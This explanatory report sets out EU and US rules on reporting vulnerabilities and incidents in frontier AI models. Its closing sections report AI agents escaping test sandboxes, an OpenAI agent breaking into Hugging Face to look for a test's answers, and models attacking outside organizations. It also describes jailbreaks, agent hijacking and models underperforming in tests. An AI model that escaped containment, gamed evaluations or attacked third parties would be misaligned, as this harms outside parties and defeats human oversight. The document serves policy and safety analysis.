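# Vulnerability reporting obligations for frontier AI models under EU and U.S. rules

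## What is a vulnerability in an AI model, and who might have to be told?

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit. Vulnerability reporting means telling someone about it, usually the product's maker first, sometimes a public authority, and eventually the public. For decades, researchers and software companies did this mostly by custom. The European Union now requires some of this reporting by law, and both the EU and the United States have written rules for companies that build frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though each law defines the category differently. For such a company, "vulnerability reporting" can mean three things.

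A vulnerability can be a model flaw, meaning a weakness in a trained model or its safeguards that lets someone make the model behave as its developer did not intend. The familiar example is a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, a cyberattack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that an alleged jailbreak of this sort led the U.S. government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

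A vulnerability can also be in the ordinary software around the model, such as login pages, session handling, or the program that lets a model operate a browser. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two that CAISI, a U.S. government body that tests AI models, found in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, they let an outsider control a session remotely and impersonate the user. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. A single attack can exploit both the model and the code around it. CAISI's demonstration attack chained conventional software flaws with a hijacking of the AI agent and worked about half the time.

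An AI-found vulnerability is a software vulnerability, usually in someone else's product, that an AI model discovered. The flaw is in the software rather than the model. For example, a developer might use a model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to examine a widely used open-source program and find a bug that the program's maintainers don't know about.

### Weakness, event, ability

The vocabulary of AI reporting is loose. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting system, tries to make it more precise by defining a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. A capability, by contrast, is what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting bugs, whether or not anyone misuses it.

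A weakness in a model's safeguards is easy to confuse with a dangerous capability, even in a single case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the Fable 5 suspension in one passage to the alleged jailbreak and in another to the model's cyber capabilities. A better safeguard addresses the concern about the jailbreak but may not address the concern about the capabilities.

The main EU and U.S. federal rules each start from a different concept. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected software and hardware, starts from the vulnerability, which it defines as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Manufacturers must notify authorities of a vulnerability only if it is actively exploited, meaning that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. They must also report severe security incidents.

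The EU AI Act asks about incidents. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

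The Act's preamble mentions the "circumvention of safety measures", which is close to a description of a jailbreak, but in a passage on how developers should protect their models. The same passage, AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115*, calls for reporting when the development or use of a model causes a serious incident.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, concerns the capabilities of AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A model could qualify even if it has no known flaw and has not been involved in an incident.

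If a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets hacking advice out of a frontier model and privately tells the developer before anyone else has used it, that message may be the only report anyone makes. No harm has followed, so there is no serious incident under the AI Act. No malicious actor has exploited the jailbreak, so the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to notify does not arise, even if a model flaw counts as a vulnerability in a product. The executive order concerns how well the model hacks and does not require the developer to report anything.

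### How ordinary software flaws are handled

The researcher in that example followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a long-standing practice in which the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes it once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), an early proposal to extend the practice to AI, cites some 30 years of its use in the cybersecurity community.

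In the usual process for software, someone who discovers a flaw reports it to the supplier. Both keep it quiet for an embargo period while the supplier writes a patch, the corrected code. If the flaw affects several suppliers, a coordinator can help. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has coordinated fixes and embargoes since 1988. On an agreed date, the supplier releases the patch with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw. Users then install the patch.

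Along the way, the flaw normally gets a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalog that gives each publicly known vulnerability one identifier so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same bug. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorized organizations assign the numbers, and the one whose remit fits best, often the supplier itself, gets the first chance to do so. An organization should assign a number whether or not a patch exists, but must reject the number if the flaw never becomes public. The program is voluntary and imposes no disclosure policy of its own. Its rules describe embargoes and agreed dates only as common practice.

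The embargo exists largely to prevent a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers know about, or could learn about, before the supplier has a fix. The name refers to the zero days the supplier has had to repair it. AI-found vulnerabilities increase this risk because a developer with a capable model may know of many unpatched flaws in other people's software at once. In its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial for frontier AI companies, the CVE Program asks participants to have humans validate what their models find, to notify the supplier or maintainer before publishing, and to minimize avoidable zero-day exposure.

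### Why the routine fits models badly

All of this assumes that a bug is located in specific lines of code. A programmer rewrites those lines and releases version 2.1, and anyone still running 2.0 knows to update. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and there are usually no faulty lines to rewrite.

The chipmaker NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that susceptibility to hostile prompts is a property of machine learning systems in general, so a CVE number on one model would only restate that fact and give users nothing to act on. NVIDIA would assign numbers to the surrounding software instead, with a possible exception for weights deliberately poisoned during training. This is a vendor's view, and the CVE rules only partly support it. They forbid deciding whether to assign a number solely because the technology is AI, but they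 advise against treating the bypass of a detector as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect the pattern in question. A jailbreak that gets past a safety filter looks much like such a bypass.

The definitions also differ. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as something that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, or allows the violation of a security policy. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in nearly the same words but extend the policy to cover safety and "other undesirable effects". A chatbot that explains how to build a weapon clearly has a flaw under the second definition, but it is doubtful whether it has a vulnerability under the first.

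Whether flaws in AI models can be patched is disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Google's view that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines and that disclosure programs are the wrong tool. They disagree, writing that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Yet research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four frontier models. A developer can probably fix the jailbreak it hears about and still have many others open, so "fixed" means less here than it does for software.

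A second difficulty is specifying which version of a model a report concerns. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told them that a useful report has to identify the model, the version, the access route and the user's location. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. The developer also usually runs the model on its own servers, so it can change the filters around the model without users installing or noticing anything.

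A flaw in an AI model may also not belong to a single developer. When several products contain the same vulnerable code, the CVE rules give the flaw one number, which every affected supplier can look up. But the same jailbreak may defeat two rival models that share no code. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls findings of this type "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". The finder currently has to write to each developer separately. If the finder reported through a bug bounty, a program that pays people for reporting flaws, its confidentiality agreement may leave it unclear whether they are allowed to tell a second developer.

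People who find a vulnerability in an AI model often have no obvious place to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. That sample includes many vendors other than frontier developers. Among frontier developers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave identified only OpenAI and Anthropic as offering any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs.

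### What a regulation can do and an executive order cannot

Law might fill the gaps that custom leaves, but the EU and the U.S. have used very different legal instruments. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act are both EU regulations. EUR-Lex's entry *Regulation* explains that a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies in every member state without any national law to implement it. Regulations address general categories of people and companies, and anyone who falls into a category has the duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name counts as a provider. This includes companies established elsewhere, so American developers that sell in Europe are covered.

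An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014) quotes the standard description, from a 1957 congressional report, that such orders generally govern officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly". An order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress gave the president. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court struck the order down because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him the power to issue it.

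In practice, an executive order can affect what a company does in three ways. First, a statute may already give the government power over private parties. The Supreme Court upheld orders that cancelled private claims on Iranian assets because an emergency-powers act allowed them. Second, the government may attach conditions to its contracts, though a court struck down President Clinton's attempt to deny federal contracts to employers that permanently replaced strikers, because it conflicted with labor law. Third, the company may agree to comply.

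Executive Order 14409 takes the third route with developers. It describes its framework for early access to models as voluntary and states that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, again in voluntary collaboration with industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that coverage has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

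Executive orders are also easy to undo, since a later president can generally revoke one at will (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). President Biden signed the previous major order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A statute is harder to repeal, and states, like Congress, can pass laws that impose reporting duties on developers.

The table sets out the main EU and U.S. federal rules and the CVE pilot. The recipients include CSIRTs, which are national computer security incident response teams, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A single online platform serves both, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

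| Rule | Who has the duty | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models | A serious incident | The Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, notification | Manufacturers of connected software or hardware | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | The designated CSIRT and ENISA | Yes, since September 11, 2026 |
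| Cyber Resilience Act, components | The same manufacturers | Any vulnerability they identify in a component built into their product | Whoever makes or maintains the component | Yes, from December 11, 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers may take part | Nothing; developers may offer early access to covered frontier models | The federal government | On agencies only |
| CVE pilot for frontier AI companies | Companies that join | An AI-found vulnerability that the company plans to publish | The software's supplier or maintainer, then the public | No, only a condition of taking part |

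## What must developers test for and protect under the EU AI Act?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to attack their own models in search of dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, and protect the models from theft and intrusion. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers must meet them before any harm occurs, whereas the Act requires an incident report only after serious harm.

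### Which developers have these duties

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model can fall into that category in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can change this threshold without a new law.

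Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. A company that has planned a large enough training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends. It can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

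The second route is designation by the Commission, which can place a model in the category because of its capabilities or reach, even if its training compute stayed below the threshold. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the process can start when the panel, a body of 60 outside experts, votes by simple majority to send the Commission an alert. A model trained with little compute but very good at breaking into computers could enter the category this way.

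Foreign developers that place a model on the EU market must also appoint a representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Besides selling access to a model, a developer can place it on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

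### What Article 55 requires, and what it leaves open

Article 55(1)(a) requires developers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail or misbehave.

The testing is meant to find and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU market or society significantly, and can spread at scale. This definition limits what a developer has to look for. A jailbreak that gets a model to help attack power grids is clearly relevant, while one that makes it swear is not. Many model flaws fall in between, and the developer is the first to judge whether they are relevant.

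Point (a) does not set a number of tests or a pass mark, and it does not require outsiders to do the testing. It requires the developer to document the testing, but not to report individual flaws to anyone.

Under point (b), developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. This duty is broader than testing because it covers risks from a model's development, release and use. The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable after mitigation.

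Point (d) requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, such as the data centers that hold its weights. Recital 115 of the Act mentions accidental leaks, unauthorized releases, theft of the model and circumvention of safety measures. The Act does not define "adequate", and it is unclear how far point (d) extends to the ordinary software around a model. For example, the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI found let an outsider take over a user's session, which is not obviously an attack on the model or its data center.

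Article 15 is much more specific about technical attacks. It names data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to corrupt what a model learns, and adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. It also mentions "model flaws" but does not define them. However, Article 15 covers only high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for hiring or law enforcement, and a general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system. It also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A new Article 42(3) treats high-risk systems that meet certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

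### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail missing from Article 55 is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for general-purpose AI that the Commission published in July 2025. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may rely on the code to show that they comply. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

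The 2026 amendments made the Code's legal status clearer and somewhat weaker. They removed from Article 56(6) the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. According to the amending regulation's preamble, codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. A company that has signed and followed the Code is in a good position, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can still find that the company has broken the Act.

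The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. SpaceXAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission has offered signatories a lighter administrative burden. According to Euronews (2025), it also warned that companies that do not sign can expect more scrutiny.

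The Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. Under Measure 3.2, they evaluate the model for each such risk using methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much the model helps a human attacker. They also have to do some open-ended testing to find unexpected behavior. Under Appendix 3.2, testers should draw out as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker with similar tools could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming in tests.

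Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. Cyber offence includes finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits automatically, so a signatory has to measure how good its model is at finding flaws in software. If the model finds real, unpatched flaws in someone else's product during such a test, the appendix treats them as evidence about the model and gives no instructions for handling them.

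Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to obtain independent external evaluations in addition to their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the model. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, including the company's vulnerability disclosure policy. That policy cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. This is the closest the Code comes to coordinated vulnerability disclosure for model flaws, but it protects chosen evaluators rather than anyone who finds a jailbreak.

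Finding a weakness is supposed to lead to a better safeguard. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and its seventh point deals with AI agents.

For the protection of weights, Measure 6.1 has each signatory state which attackers its security should withstand, at least outsiders without state backing and insiders. Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4 then describe the protections. They include:

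- a register of all devices and places that store unreleased weights, with encryption (Appendix 4.2)
- sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, that make it harder for a model to copy itself out, and checks for tampering with training data (Appendix 4.4)
- security red-teaming, bug bounties where appropriate, and a secure channel through which outsiders can report security problems (Appendix 4.5)

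A company may use other protections that achieve the same aims. It does not have to apply these measures to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

### How test results reach the AI Office

Under the Act alone, the AI Office sees few test results unless it asks for them. Article 53 and Annex XI require developers to keep technical documentation describing their evaluations, results and adversarial testing, but developers have to provide it only on request. Signatories of the Code send the Office much more information without being asked.

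| Document | What it contains | When the AI Office gets it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | That a model meets the condition for systemic risk | Within two weeks | Article 52, binding |
| Technical documentation | Evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing, the model's design | On request | Article 53 and Annex XI, binding |
| Safety and Security Framework | The company's general process for assessing and reducing systemic risk | Within five business days after the company confirms it | Measure 1.4, signatories only |
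| Model Report | Test results, safeguards and the reasons for releasing a particular model | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Measure 7.7, signatories only |
| Updated Model Report | Changes in the model or its risks | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Measure 7.6, signatories only |

The Model Report matters most for vulnerability reporting. Under Measure 7.3, it includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see some raw material as well as the company's conclusions. Measure 7.4 adds reports from external evaluators. If red-teamers find before launch that a jailbreak gets the model to give serious help with hacking, the AI Office should learn of it from the Model Report, even if no attacker has used the jailbreak and no incident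 has occurred.

The report is limited to systemic risk, and the company decides which findings bear on it. Because the report goes to a regulator, it does not alert rival developers whose models have the same flaw. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups with a related complaint. Its signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation results.

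The AI Office can also learn of suspected violations from people who work with model providers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for these reports. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model under Article 93. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer for breaching Article 55, giving misleading answers, or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation in force since August 10, which Future of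 Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces, covers practical matters such as the technical means of access and the choice of independent experts.

Regulation 2026/1744 did not change these articles or Articles 51 to 55, so the delay to the high-risk rules gives frontier developers no extra time to meet Article 55. With some exceptions, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would normally include a developer's own chatbot. For those systems, but not for the models themselves, new Articles 75a to 75d let officials enter and seal business premises, make a company's promises binding, and impose daily penalty payments.

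It is less certain that the office has enough staff to use all this. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, which recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Commission is also building its own secure environments to test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

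### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has preferred to talk with developers before taking formal steps, and the Act itself provides for a "structured dialogue" at that stage. The Office spent the year before August 2026 helping developers comply, especially those that had signed the Code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, calls the approach in that period very cooperative.

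The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the U.S., Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security and the other about copyright and training data. The second set went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance dialogues. Some developers seem to have avoided a request altogether through dialogue. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained that the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

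In the most serious cases, OpenAI disclosed over the summer that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarizes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The topics Virkkunen listed for the first round of requests included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

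Whether Article 55 covers these events is disputed. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exempts the tests. The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose, which does not easily describe an accidental escape. The Commission's better argument is probably that Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks from a model's development. The word "development" would have little effect there if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter similarly told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

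In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk notes. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

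## When must an incident be reported to the EU AI Office?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' attacks on other organizations before making them public, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required them to. Under Article 55(1)(c), developers of models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information about the incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident in general terms and sets no deadline in days for these reports.

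### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

The words "incident or malfunctioning" cover more than malfunctions, so a chatbot that works exactly as designed could be involved in a serious incident if it helps someone cause a death. The words "directly or indirectly" include harm that AI causes through a human decision. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, a Polish newspaper's guide to the rules, gives the example of a person who causes serious harm by acting on a faulty AI output.

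The four kinds of harm have different thresholds. Any death qualifies, while harm to health, property or the environment must be serious. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. Read literally, this might exclude a major power cut if engineers can fully restore the supply. The word "serious" is not applied to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so on a literal reading even a minor breach could qualify.

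DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticized it for this.

Another difficulty is that the definition concerns AI systems, while Article 55 applies to developers of models. A model is one component of a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI built on its own models. The distinction hardly matters if a chatbot contributes to a death, but it matters more if a thief copies a model's weights from a server, because no AI system has malfunctioned or even been running. Recital 115, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, partly addresses this by calling for a report when the "development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself.

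The definition also omits cybersecurity breaches, which are the incidents that frontier developers have had. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Commission's non-binding guidelines count such breaches as serious incidents. Under the Act alone, a breach counts only if it causes one of the four harms. A breach that exposed personal data might qualify, since EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. According to Fischer and Presta, most known attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data.

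### What signatories of the Code must do

Companies that signed the voluntary Code of Practice have more specific instructions in Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

Signatories first have to look for incidents. Under Measure 9.1, they review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also tell users, companies that build on their models, and other outsiders how to report incidents to them or to the authorities. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains the Commission's reasoning that tracking has to begin before an incident because the relevant information is often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a developer learns of it.

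These channels matter to outsiders because the AI Office's public complaints tool excludes complaints about model developers' obligations under Articles 53 to 55, including this duty (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

Measure 9.2 lists what signatories must report. The first report covers seven points:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
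3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the material that shows the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or plans to do
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

Later reports add a root cause analysis and any related patterns the company found while monitoring the model. A model flaw should appear in the root cause analysis, because that analysis must cover the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. If an attacker used a jailbreak, the AI Office should learn how it worked. If the company does not yet know something, it notes what is missing and still files the report.

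The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines:

| Report | When it is required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
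| First | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| First | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| First | A person's death | 10 days |
| First | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Intermediate | The incident is still unresolved | At least every four weeks after the first report |
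| Final | The company has resolved the incident | 60 days after resolution |

The deadlines for a first report run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If the company knew about the incident for weeks before discovering the connection, those weeks do not count. Weekends presumably count, since the Code uses "days" here and "business days" elsewhere. The Code allows exceptions to these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances.

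The company must report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly, even if it has no proof. The Code does not specify whether such a suspicion counts as awareness and starts the reporting period, so a cautious company would assume that it does.

A company that waits for its internal investigation to finish therefore risks reporting too late. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. The company later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A similar delay after a serious cybersecurity breach in the EU would probably miss the five-day deadline by several weeks.

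### An example: stolen weights

Suppose on Monday, March 1, 2027, security staff at a company that has signed the Code notice unusual traffic leaving a storage server. They know someone has broken in, but they have no reason yet to think a model is involved, so the five-day reporting period has not started.

On Wednesday, March 3, the company learns from the server's logs that the intruder opened the files containing the weights of its newest model. The Code defines exfiltration to include unauthorized access to weights as well as their transfer, so the company doesn't have to establish that the intruder copied them. Its first report is due by Monday, March 8.

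The company files on March 8. It describes the break-in and the model, and says it does not know who the intruder was. The incident is still unresolved, so the company sends intermediate reports by April 5 and May 3. By then, it has found that the intruder did copy the weights, using a contractor's stolen password.

On May 14, the company finishes closing the route the intruder used and taking measures against the risks from the stolen copy. Although it cannot recover the weights, the Code treats an incident as resolved once the company has adopted measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The final report, with the root cause analysis, is therefore due by July 13, 2027. Measure 9.4 requires the company to keep records for at least five years, so it must keep documents dated July 13, 2027 until at least July 13, 2032.

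A developer that has not signed the Code would have a less certain duty to report. It could argue that the theft was not an incident "of an AI system", or that copying data is not serious harm to property. The Commission could answer that the weights of a frontier model are extremely valuable and that its guidelines cover cybersecurity breaches. A signatory could make the same arguments, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, but it would then be disputing a deadline that it agreed to and that expressly mentions weights.

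### Near misses and flaws that have harmed nobody

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories do not have to file a separate incident report for a near miss. However, when they report a later incident, the patterns they must describe include data on near misses that are probably connected to it. For instance, if attackers tried a jailbreak 40 times before it contributed to a death, the report on the death should mention the earlier attempts.

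Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act never mentions near misses, but that signatories must consider them when they identify systemic risks, reassess their safety frameworks and update their Model Reports.

A flaw that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident. Article 55(1)(c) therefore does not require a report on an unused jailbreak, even one that reliably gets a model to plan attacks on power grids, or on a security hole in the servers that store a model's weights, as long as nobody has got in. If an attacker used the jailbreak to cause serious and irreversible damage to a grid, a signatory would have two days to report the incident.

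The AI Office might still learn of the unused jailbreak from an updated Model Report. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the model's risks are acceptable. A jailbreak this serious could do that. The company must normally send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. But the company only has to complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time", and it makes the first judgment about whether the jailbreak is serious enough to require one.

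### High-risk systems and national authorities

Under a separate duty in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. These authorities are the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU law.

Article 73 uses the same definition of a serious incident, but its deadlines are set by law and apply whether or not a provider has signed a code. Providers must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days at most, but 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Gazeta Prawna, a provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Article 73 has no five-day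 category for cybersecurity breaches.

The 15-day deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, whereas the Code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. One event can trigger both duties. If a hospital's high-risk triage software, built on a frontier model, contributes to a patient's death, the software's provider reports to the national authority. The model's developer reports to the AI Office, but may do so weeks later if it takes that long to learn of its model's involvement.

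The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until November 7. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2, 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft narrows the fundamental rights part of the definition, so that only significant, large-scale interference with those rights would be reportable. But frontier developers can't simply rely on this reading, because the draft expressly does not address Article 55(1)(c) (European Commission, 2025).

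Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet because the 2026 amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems.

### What developers have reported so far

The best-documented notification concerns an attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the attack began on July 9, 2026, during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit vulnerabilities. The agent used a previously unknown software flaw to get from the test environment onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

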